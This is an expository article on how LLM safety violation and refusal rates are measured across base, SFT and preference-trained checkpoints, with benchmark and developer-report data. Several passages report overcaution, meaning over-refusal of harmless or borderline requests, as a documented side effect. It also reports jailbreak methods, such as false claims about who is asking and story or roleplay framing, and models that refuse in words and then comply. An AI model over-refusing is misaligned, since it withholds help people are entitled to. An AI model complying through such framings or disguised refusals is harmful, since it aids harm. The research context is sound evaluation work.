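# Safety violation rates before and after RLHF: what benchmarks show about harmlessness and what they cannot show

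## How violations and refusals are counted before and after preference training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers use it to make models more useful and to stop them from helping with harmful requests, such as those for a scam script or instructions to build a weapon. They usually report the safety effect as a fall in the violation rate, which is the share of answers to a set of harmful requests that break a stated safety rule. Readers tend to take a low rate as a sign that a model is harmless, meaning that it does not cause or assist harm in the situations where people use it.

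Suppose a developer reports that violations fell from 40% to 5%. These figures depend on which earlier model produced the 40%, which requests both models received, and how a person or program decided that an answer broke the rule.

### The training sequence

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict text. A base model may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example requests paired with the answers the developer wants, including refusals. Preference training comes next and uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, during this process, and a before-and-after comparison tests two of them.

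RLHF is the older form of preference training. As Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, describe it, the developer first trains a reward model, which takes a request x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). Training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, starting from the SFT checkpoint, so that its answers earn a high value of

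R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · KL( π(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the same probability for the fixed SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It equals the average of log(π/π_SFT) over answers drawn from the model in training, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the SFT model; Kirk and colleagues used 0.05. The penalty guards against over-optimization, in which the model finds answers that score well on the reward model without being good answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it at every token (a word or piece of a word) when they trained OpenAI's InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*,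 2022). The penalty does not preserve the variety of a model's answers, which Kirk and colleagues found to be lower after RLHF than after SFT.

This formula has no term for harm. The trained model's safety depends only on r, which reflects what the raters preferred, and on the habits the SFT model already has. Preference training can therefore raise or lower a violation rate, as an example with invented rewards shows. The policy that maximizes the objective multiplies the SFT model's odds of one answer over another by e raised to the power (difference in reward)/β. Suppose β is 0.05 and the SFT model complies with a certain harmful request 10% of the time and refuses otherwise. If the reward model scores refusal 0.1 higher, the odds of refusal grow by a factor of about 7.4, and compliance drops to about 1.5%. If it scores compliance 0.1 higher instead, compliance rises to about 45%.

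Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model. It trains the model on preference pairs to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against a fixed reference model. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) presents DPO as an equivalent way to pursue the RLHF objective. This openly published recipe from the Allen Institute for AI runs from base model to SFT to DPO and ends with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks the model's answer, for example to a mathematics problem, and the model receives a constant reward if the answer is correct. RLVR involves no preferences, so a "final" model trained this way reflects more than preference training. The source of the preferences also matters. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated candidate answers on helpfulness,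 instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not separately on harmlessness.

### What a violation rate averages

For each answer, a scorer records 1 if the answer breaks the safety rule and 0 if it does not. The violation rate is the average of these labels over the prompts. With n prompts and K sampled answers to each, it is

V = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ h(xᵢ, yᵢₖ)

where h is the 0-or-1 label for the k-th answer to prompt i. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, call this quantity the unsafe rate; other authors write of an attack success rate or a fulfillment rate. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but the label h need not mean the same thing.

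A violation rate also depends on how missing answers are counted. Latif and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on 1,200 harmful prompts. It produced a scorable final answer to only 765 of them, and 140 of those answers were violations. The violation rate is 18.3% if only scorable answers are counted, or 11.7% if missing answers count as safe. Latif and colleagues reject the lower figure as evidence of safer behavior, because a model that reaches its length limit before answering has not refused.

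### The main benchmarks

HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is one of three collections of harmful requests that recur in the literature. It contains 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text only and 110 with an image, ranging from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and copyright violation. Mazeika and colleagues built it to compare methods of attack, so its standard score is the share of attack prompts that elicit the harmful behavior. Lambert and colleagues instead sent 321 of the requests to their models and reported the share that the models refused, so a high "HarmBench score" is good in their tables but bad in the original ones.

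*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 unsafe instructions, ten in each of 44 categories. The equal split corrects an imbalance in ten earlier datasets, which had about a third as many self-harm requests as fraud requests. A further 8,800 prompts restate the same instructions in 20 ways, including slang, misspelling, persuasion, ciphers and translation.

The largest of the three is AILuminate, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) developed for the industry consortium MLCommons. It has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, half for practice and half kept secret for official grading. Some prompts ask for harmful content outright, while others add a misleading excuse, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert attacker who adapts to the model's replies, and Ghosh and colleagues expect such an attacker to get a substantially higher violation rate. Each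 test is one prompt and one response, so the benchmark leaves out hazards that appear only in longer contexts or after repeated interaction.

AILuminate also turns the violation rate into a grade. "Excellent" requires at most 0.1% violating responses, but the other grades are relative to a reference system, which Ghosh and colleagues derive from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. "Good", for instance, means a violation rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of the reference system. A model could keep the same violation rate and get a lower grade as those open models improve.

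General instruction-following benchmarks contain few or no harmful requests, so a higher score after preference training is evidence of usefulness but does not measure the violation rate. AlpacaEval takes its requests from open instruction and dialogue datasets and reports how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a fixed comparison answer. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer satisfies a formal constraint, such as having exactly three paragraphs.

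### Four choices behind the number

The choice of **prompts** can affect the measured violation rate more than any other choice in the test. In tests by Latif and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, fulfilled 13.1% of the SORRY-Bench instructions in their original wording. When the prompts kept the same harmful intent but gave a false account of who was asking or why, the same model fulfilled 91.5%.

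The **safety rule** decides what counts as a violation, and the rules disagree on ordinary cases. Under SORRY-Bench, an answer counts as fulfillment if it has substantial content that directly helps with the unsafe instruction, even if it opens with an apology or includes an ethical warning. Any other answer counts as refusal, even one that begins "Sure" but supplies nothing useful. AILuminate's rule permits more. An answer may describe a crime without enabling or encouraging it, and a character in a story may urge an accomplice to rob a bank. Legal or medical advice is acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer. SORRY-Bench also has a legal-advice category, but a disclaimer makes no difference there. The same careful answer to a legal question can therefore raise a model's rate on SORRY-Bench but not on AILuminate.

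**Sampling settings** control how the model generates its answers. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens generated could alone change the success rate by up to 30% under the phrase-matching scores of earlier work, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens. Temperature, which controls randomness, matters less at usual values. For the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, another open model, Latif and colleagues measured fulfillment rates on SORRY-Bench of 3.0% to 4.1% at temperatures up to 1.0, and 8.3% at 1.3. At 1.6, the rate was zero by the benchmark's own judge, because the output had degenerated into useless text.

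The **scorer** is a human rater or a judge, a program that labels answers in a rater's place. Judges make errors and differ in how they apply a rule. For the same OLMo 3 checkpoint, one judge labeled 3.0% of answers as violations, while SORRY-Bench's own judge labeled 14.2% as violations.

Comparing two checkpoints is informative to the extent that all four choices are the same for both. When two developers publish different rates, the difference may come from any of these choices.

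### Refusals

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. It needs to be reported separately for harmful and harmless requests, since developers want it to be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. The rate for harmless requests is called the false refusal rate. It is needed to interpret a low violation rate, because a model can avoid all violations by declining every request.

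Some scores combine results on unsafe and safe requests. XSTest, which Lambert and colleagues included in their safety suite, contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that use similar vocabulary. They report a single accuracy, which counts refusals of unsafe prompts and compliance with safe ones as correct. A model would score 44% by refusing every prompt and 56% by answering every prompt. A middling score therefore does not show whether a model's errors are mostly answers to unsafe prompts or refusals of safe ones.

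### Two meanings of "before RLHF"

The "before" model can be either the base model or the SFT model. A comparison with the base model measures the effect of everything the developer did after pretraining. Crediting RLHF or DPO with the result requires a comparison with the SFT model, which measures what preference training added. Ouyang and colleagues compared their RLHF models with both the SFT models and GPT-3, the base model.

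Comparing a preference-trained model with its base model can give the opposite result from comparing it with the SFT checkpoint. Latif and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B Instruct at each stage. On SORRY-Bench, the violation rate was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after SFT and 5.3% after DPO. On the public AILuminate prompts, it was 35.4%, 4.8% and 8.9%. A developer could truthfully report that violations on SORRY-Bench fell by 34 percentage points between the base model and the DPO model, even though they rose during preference training. That rise amounts to about ten answers out of 436, and a second run of the unchanged SFT checkpoint gave 3.9%, so it would be weak evidence on its own. The rise on AILuminate is 4.1 points, or about fifty answers out of 1,200, while repeated runs differed by 0.6 points, so it is harder to attribute to chance.

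The violation rate after SFT is often low because developers include refusals in the SFT data. In Tülu 3, about 111,000 of the 939,000 SFT prompts came from safety and noncompliance datasets. Much of the possible reduction in violations may therefore happen before preference training begins.

The base model's rate has another weakness as a baseline because the format changed along with the training. Latif and colleagues used a plain text-completion format for the base model and a chat format for the later checkpoints, as is natural for each. The label is also 1 only for text that gives substantive help, so a base model that rambles or changes the subject receives a 0. The 61% of base-model answers on SORRY-Bench that were not violations were therefore not necessarily refusals.

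### A worked example

The following invented numbers show how the rates relate. A developer sends 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests to three checkpoints of one model and labels every answer to a harmful request for whether the model declined and whether the answer broke the rule.

| | Base | SFT | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: declines, no violation | 4 | 150 | 120 |
| Harmful: declines, but violates | 2 | 10 | 4 |
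| Harmful: does not decline, no violation | 114 | 24 | 66 |
| Harmful: does not decline, violates | 80 | 16 | 10 |
| **Violation rate** | 41% | 13% | 7% |
| **Refusal rate, harmful requests** | 3% | 80% | 62% |
| Harmless: declines | 2 | 36 | 12 |
| **False refusal rate** | 1% | 18% | 6% |

The ten SFT answers in the second row are worded as refusals but still provide what was requested. When asked for a phishing email, the model says that it cannot help with fraud and then supplies a sample "for awareness". A scorer that searches for apologetic phrases would count all ten as refusals.

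The third row counts answers that are neither refusals nor violations. For the base model, these are mostly text that drifts away from the request. For the preference-trained model, they are real answers. For example, when asked how to launder money through a restaurant, it explains in general terms what money laundering is and why it is illegal. The preference-trained model gives 42 more such answers than the SFT model, which is why its refusal rate is 18 points lower even though its violation rate is also lower.

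If only the refusal rates were available and every answer that was not a refusal counted as a violation, violations would appear to rise from 20% to 38% during preference training. A single accuracy over all 400 requests, computed as for XSTest, would also make the model look worse after preference training. Accuracy is 51% for the base model, 81% after SFT and 78% after preference training, even though the preference-trained model breaks the rule about half as often as the SFT model and refuses a third as many harmless requests.

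## Human ratings in developers' reports from 2022 to 2024

Much of the early evidence that RLHF makes language models safer came from the companies that trained them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hired people to compare answers, attack models or label violations, and published the results alongside new models in 2022 and 2023. Those models are several generations old, so their scores are little guide to current systems. But developers still make the same kinds of comparison, and what a comparison shows about RLHF depends largely on which model is the baseline.

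### Training for helpfulness alone

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank model outputs, mostly for prompts from OpenAI's customers. During training, OpenAI put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, even when a request was potentially harmful. The contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

The main safety test measured toxicity, meaning rude or hateful language. It used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for a model to complete. Ouyang and colleagues drew 5,000 openings, spread about evenly from mild to toxic, and ran them with no instruction, with a request for polite and respectful text, and with a request for maximally biased and offensive text. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated each completion. These are the average scores for the largest models, which have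 175 billion parameters:

| Instruction | GPT-3 (base) | SFT | RLHF | InstructGPT (RLHF mixed with pretraining) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

According to the paper's summary, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, the base model. That result holds only with the respectful instruction. InstructGPT's average toxicity with that instruction is almost the same as the SFT checkpoint's. It is slightly higher than the checkpoint's with no instruction and 56% higher with the offensive instruction. Preference training seems to have made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

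Contractors also rated completions of 1,729 openings, with and without the respectful instruction. Like the automatic scorer, they found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with that instruction and about as toxic without it. They rated the SFT model least toxic, but they also liked its completions least and thought they fitted the openings worst. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the SFT model wrote very short or degenerate text, which would earn a low toxicity score without being a good answer.

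The paper includes an example picked to show how the model handles harmful prompts. The prompt asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with more questions of the same sort, such as how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave advice on stealing. On requests like this, the violation rate could rise after training because the model had become more capable of answering.

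### Adding harmlessness to the preferences

Anthropic's first large RLHF project collected preferences about harm as well as helpfulness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate dataset for each. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for assistance and picked the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke toxic language or get help with a harmful goal, a practice called red teaming, and picked the more harmful reply. Training then favored the less harmful one. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "harmful" meant.

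The "before" model had 52 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained it to behave as though examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue preceded every conversation, but had not used SFT on human-written answers. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of preference training fairly well, although the starting model already had some guidance about safety.

Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose between their replies. Bai and colleagues converted the results to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which a model with a lead of d points wins a share of comparisons equal to

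P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of comparisons. This shows which model people found less harmful, but not how often either model broke a safety rule. One model could win most comparisons even if every answer from both models broke a rule, or if none did.

Models trained on both datasets were much less harmful by this measure, while models trained only on helpfulness were far easier to provoke. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did significantly worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply to a red-team prompt. It would therefore have rewarded the more harmful reply more often than not, which helps to explain the difference. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, started with helpful-only RLHF models and set out to make them harmless, so its models had already been through RLHF before their safety training began.

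Harmlessness training also led many early models to give the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to the data. A flat refusal was enough to score well on red-team prompts, and because workers kept choosing the worse reply, the conversations contained few examples of a good answer to a persistent attacker. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF.

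### Attacks on four kinds of model

A companion study used red teaming to measure safety as well as to collect training data. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful replies. The study assigned them at random, without telling them which model they faced, to one of four types:

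- a plain language model that saw one example dialogue;
- a prompted model that saw 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue;
- a rejection-sampling model, which drew 16 replies from the prompted model and kept the two that a preference model scored as least harmful;
- an RLHF model, which started as the prompted model and learned to score well on the same preference model.

Each type came in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The RLHF model started as the prompted model, so comparing the two shows what preference training added.

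After each conversation, the attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4. By these ratings, the prompted model was no safer than the plain one, models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, and no type showed a clear trend with size. The second measure was the preference model's score for the most harmful reply in each conversation. On that measure, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, and the largest was as hard to attack as models with rejection sampling.

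The paper's main finding, that RLHF models become harder to red-team as they get larger, depends on the preference model's scores. These scores are weaker evidence than the human ratings would have been because, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge, the RLHF models were trained to raise them. They also report that the rejection-sampling models tended to avoid harm by being evasive, and that both methods lowered average harm but left many harmful conversations in the tail of the distribution.

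The result for the prompted model contradicted Anthropic's earlier tests on fixed prompts, in which the same 14 examples had reduced toxicity. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that fixed prompts are less adversarial than a person who adapts to each reply. Adaptive attacks make models harder to compare, since every model faces different conversations. The main results held after the researchers adjusted statistically for each attacker's skill and for how harmful the stated plan was.

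### What Llama 2 compared

The best-known safety figures for Llama 2, Meta's family of openly released models, compare its finished chat models with those of other developers. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, collected about 2,000 adversarial prompts, of which 1,351 were single messages and 623 were longer conversations. Three raters scored each answer from 1, a severe safety violation, to 5, safe and very helpful, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them gave it a 1 or 2. The Llama 2 chat models had violation rates comparable to or lower than those of ChatGPT, Falcon, MPT and Vicuna. The test included neither the pretrained Llama 2 nor its SFT checkpoint, so it cannot show how much RLHF reduced violations.

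Touvron and colleagues point out that the test has limits even as a comparison between makers. Meta set the content standards, which probably favored its own models. Falcon's violation rate was similar to that of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, but its average rating was much lower because many of its answers were a sentence or two long and earned a 3 for being safe but unhelpful. Falcon did much worse in longer conversations, where violations were more common across the models.

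For a comparison with the pretrained model, the report turns to ToxiGen, an automatic test for toxic language and hate speech about different groups. It gives the share of outputs that the metric classed as toxic:

| Model | 7B | 13B | 34B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 21.25% | 26.10% | 21.19% | 24.60% |
| Chat | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

This is a large fall, but the table does not show how much of it came from RLHF. Between the pretrained and chat versions, Meta used SFT on safe example answers, five successive versions of RLHF, and context distillation, in which the model learns to reproduce answers that it gave under a safety instruction. Toxicity also fell between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of other models, from 14.53% to 7.89% for Falcon 7B and from 22.32% to 16.33% for MPT 7B. A score near zero on ToxiGen is also weak evidence about other harms.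 Human raters still found violations by the Llama 2 chat models, relatively often in medical, financial or legal advice that lacked a disclaimer.

#### Safety scores before and after safety RLHF

Touvron and colleagues isolated one part of RLHF by comparing two intermediate checkpoints, one trained with adversarial prompts in the RLHF stage and one without. After safety RLHF, scores from Meta's safety reward model were higher and fewer answers scored near zero, while helpfulness scores stayed about the same.

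This comparison is much closer to a controlled experiment than the other Llama 2 results, but the scorer was again part of the training signal. Meta had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, a separation that the later Safe RLHF method also uses. For an answer g to a prompt p, the reward before the penalty for moving away from the starting model was based on

R(p, g) = R_safety(p, g), if p carried a safety tag or R_safety(p, g) < 0.15

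R(p, g) = R_helpfulness(p, g), otherwise

On held-out safety data, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. The safety model agreed with annotators on 94.3% of pairs in which they had called one answer significantly better, but on only 55.3% of pairs in which the difference was negligible or uncertain. The upward shift in scores is therefore good evidence that blatant violations became rarer, but weaker evidence about borderline answers.

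Meta excluded from this reward model's training data every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, a stricter policy than OpenAI's for InstructGPT. In 35% of the remaining safety data, both answers were unsafe, and the preference showed only which was better.

Meta also had more than 350 people attack successive versions of the model and counted how many prompts per person per hour produced a violation. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. On average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in the previous exercise failed against the new version. Meta had used data from these exercises for training, so the 90% may partly reflect exposure to the same attacks. Both results also reflect every other change between versions.

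#### More safety data and more false refusals

To find out how safety data affected helpfulness, Touvron and colleagues trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples. They added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. The paper places this experiment in the RLHF stage, but it describes two epochs of fine-tuning from the pretrained model, as in SFT. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the amount of safety data than about reinforcement learning.

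As the share of safety data grew, average safety scores improved and the worst-scoring answers gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness scores stayed constant, so judging by these averages alone, the added safety data did not appear to reduce helpfulness.

A separate test measured false refusals. The researchers trained a classifier to detect refusals and applied it to the helpfulness prompts and to 210 borderline prompts, which sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a type of candy. False refusals increased with the amount of safety data on both sets. On the helpfulness prompts they remained rare, at about 0.05%, even with all the safety data. They were much more common on the borderline prompts, where the model sometimes reacted to a word such as "bomb" rather than to the request. An average over ordinary prompts can hide this effect because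 so few of them are borderline.

### Comparing one generation with the next

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 was 82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content than GPT-3.5, an earlier model that OpenAI had also trained with RLHF. The figure compares two generations of models, so it includes the effects of changes in pretraining as well as in safety training, and it does not show what RLHF did to GPT-4. The reduction is also relative, so it could describe a fall from 50% to 9% or from 5% to 0.9%.

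According to the report, GPT-4 also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often than GPT-3.5 on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm. On RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

The GPT-4 Technical Report explains why OpenAI changed its RLHF method. After ordinary RLHF, models could still give advice on committing crimes, and they could also refuse innocuous requests. OpenAI attributes some of these errors to incomplete instructions for the people who compared answers. It added safety-related prompts and a second reward from GPT-4 classifiers, which used a written rubric to sort each answer into categories such as a well-worded refusal, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe answer. Training then rewarded refusals of harmful requests and answers to safe ones. In the report's examples, an early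 version of GPT-4 gave an overview of bomb-making and refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later version refused the first request and answered the second. Both versions are GPT-4, but these are individual examples, not rates.

A developer's policy can also change between model generations. Xie and colleagues applied the same rule to two OpenAI models and found that GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, while a version of the older GPT-3.5-turbo fulfilled 11%. They link the increase to OpenAI's decision to allow more answers on adult content, political topics and professional advice. Many of those answers would not violate OpenAI's updated rules.

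Google has continued to compare new models with earlier ones. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the 2.0 models as substantially safer than the 1.5 models but too quick to refuse harmless requests. It says that version 2.5 is more willing to answer, which can affect its automated safety scores. Staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the apparent declines in safety were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) also reports safety improvements over earlier Gemma models.

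### What raters can judge

People can judge what an answer provides even when its wording is misleading. Meta's testers noticed that early Llama 2 models would call a request inappropriate and then fulfill it. Raters can also follow a conversation over several turns and recognize a harmful request inside a story or a poem. Testers found that framing requests this way reliably got around the early models' refusals.

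Human raters are less able to judge an output's consequences than its content. OpenAI first asked its contractors whether an InstructGPT output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. The contractors instead labeled visible features, such as sexual or violent content. Most of these features were too rare in customers' prompts to show a statistically significant difference between models. Raters may also lack specialist knowledge. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowdworkers could tell if instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine would work. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk to test the model.

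Agreement among raters varied with the question:

| Study | What raters decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Which answer was better | 73%, between contractors |
| Bai and colleagues | Which reply was more helpful or more harmful | 63%, between researchers and crowdworkers |
| Ganguli and colleagues | How far an attack had succeeded | Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 on the five-point scale, 0.49 as yes or no |
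| Touvron and colleagues | How safe an answer was | Gwet's AC of 0.70 to 0.95 |

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 63% is low. Fleiss's kappa and Gwet's AC both equal 1 when agreement is perfect, but they correct for chance differently, so their values are not directly comparable. Meta's raters had written definitions of a violation, which may have helped them agree. They also had many easy cases. Agreement averaged 0.92 on the Llama 2 chat models, which rarely broke the rules, and was lower for models with many violations, such as Vicuna. In before-and-after comparisons, the labels may therefore be less reliable for the less safe model. Unreliable labels also affect the evaluation of automatic judges, because researchers check them against human labels.

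The choice of prompts limits a human evaluation as much as the quality of the ratings does. Meta used the same risk categories for its safety training data and its test prompts, so the test mainly covered harms that the training had targeted. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose their own topics, but about 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template that asked for insulting words. No crowdworker tried to obtain malicious code. Anthropic's own staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text when asked to play a malevolent character, an attack that does not appear in the published data.

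## Benchmark scores at each training stage of open models

To find out which stage of training made a chat model safer, researchers need to compare versions of it from different stages. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the intermediate checkpoints of its models along with the final versions, so anyone can send the same harmful requests to a model before and after preference training. Outside researchers have done this for the institute's OLMo 3 models, and the institute has reported its own safety scores for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. In most of these comparisons the model became less safe during DPO, but the institute's scores show one line of OLMo 3 models becoming safer.

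### Twelve versions of OLMo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that splits into three lines after pretraining. Instruct models give short, direct answers, while Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Both go through SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with separate versions for mathematics, code, precise instruction following, general requests and a mixture of these.

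Latif and colleagues tested all twelve versions with 7 billion parameters on 436 SORRY-Bench prompts and the 1,200 public AILuminate prompts. Each model gave one answer per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then labeled each final answer as safe or unsafe. The last column of the table gives the fulfillment rate from SORRY-Bench's own judge, which labels more answers as violations.

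| Version | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench, fulfillment by its own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
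| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
| RL-Zero, mixture | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |

The fall from the base model to the final Instruct model is the sum of the changes at each stage. In percentage points, with a minus sign where violations rose:

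- SORRY-Bench: 36.0 (SFT) − 2.3 (DPO) + 1.4 (final stage) = 35.1
- AILuminate: 30.6 (SFT) − 4.1 (DPO) − 0.9 (final stage) = 25.6

Violation rates on both benchmarks therefore fell slightly more during SFT than over training as a whole, because later training reversed some of the improvement. The SFT checkpoint scored about as well as the three commercial systems that Latif and colleagues tested in the same way, which had violation rates of 3.4% to 5.5% on SORRY-Bench and 2.5% to 4.3% on AILuminate.

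This arithmetic credits each stage with the change that followed it, but the size of that change depends on the order of the stages. SFT came first and left only 13 unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, so DPO could lower the count by at most 13 but could raise it by much more. DPO might have lowered the rate if the institute had applied it directly to the base model. Still, the figures show that this model's low violation rate did not come from preference training.

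The rates may also be low partly because OLMo 3 saw the prompts in training. Both sets of prompts were public before the institute released the model, and Latif and colleagues did not check for overlap with its training data. A model that had seen the prompts would probably refuse them more often than equivalent requests in new words.

### Whether the rise after DPO could be chance

On SORRY-Bench, the rise during DPO amounts to ten answers. A confidence interval gives a rough idea of how much a rate could vary if the benchmark had contained different prompts of the same kind. For a rate p measured on n answers, the 95% Wilson interval runs between the two values of

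[ p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This formula suits low violation rates because it works well with small counts and never extends below zero. Applying it to the counts that the published percentages imply gives these intervals for the Instruct line:

| Version | SORRY-Bench, unsafe of 436 | 95% interval | AILuminate, unsafe of 1,200 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
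| Base | 170 | 34.5–43.6% | 425 | 32.8–38.2% |
| After SFT | 13 | 1.8–5.0% | 58 | 3.8–6.2% |
| After DPO | 23 | 3.5–7.8% | 107 | 7.4–10.7% |
| Final | 17 | 2.4–6.2% | 117 | 8.2–11.6% |

A few of these counts may be off by one because of rounding, which makes no practical difference. The fall during SFT is far too large to be due to chance. The SFT and DPO intervals overlap on SORRY-Bench but not on AILuminate, so only AILuminate gives clear evidence of a rise from SFT to DPO.

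Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so a direct test is more informative. A standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.09 for SORRY-Bench and less than 0.001 for AILuminate. This test assumes the two sets of answers are independent, although both checkpoints received the same prompts. McNemar's test would account for this pairing by using only the prompts whose label changed. The SORRY-Bench totals don't show how many labels changed, so the p-value from McNemar's test could be as low as 0.002, if ten answers became unsafe and none became safe, or as high as 0.13, if the two checkpoints failed on entirely different prompts.

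Neither calculation allows for variation between runs. When Latif and colleagues repeated their test of the SFT checkpoint, only 63% of its SORRY-Bench answers and 55% of its AILuminate answers were identical to those in the first run. In the second run, the checkpoint's violation rate on SORRY-Bench matched the final model's, so that benchmark provides no good evidence that the final model is less safe. On AILuminate, the SFT checkpoint's violation rate was well below those of the later checkpoints in both runs.

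With SORRY-Bench's own judge, the rise during DPO was larger, from 14.2% to 24.9%, or roughly 47 more prompts. With another scorer, Llama Guard 2, the model kept its "Very Good" grade on AILuminate until the final stage, when it dropped to "Good". None of the scorers showed that DPO made the Instruct model safer, but the size of the measured decline varied between them.

### The reasoning and RL-Zero models

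The Think line followed a similar pattern, with higher violation rates throughout. During DPO, the rate rose from 8.9% to 12.2% on SORRY-Bench, where the intervals overlap, and from 13.8% to 18.2% on AILuminate, where they narrowly do not (12.0–15.9% and 16.1–20.4%). It then fell on both benchmarks during the final stage. Because the rise during DPO appears in both lines and on both benchmarks, it is less likely to be due to chance than a rise in any one comparison would be.

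The final Think model had a higher rate of unsafe answers than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. Reasoning may not explain this difference, since the two lines had different training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a cleaner test because users can switch reasoning on and off in the same model. Latif and colleagues found that switching it on raised the violation rate for final answers at all four sizes they tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 points. The increase for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, was not quite statistically significant.

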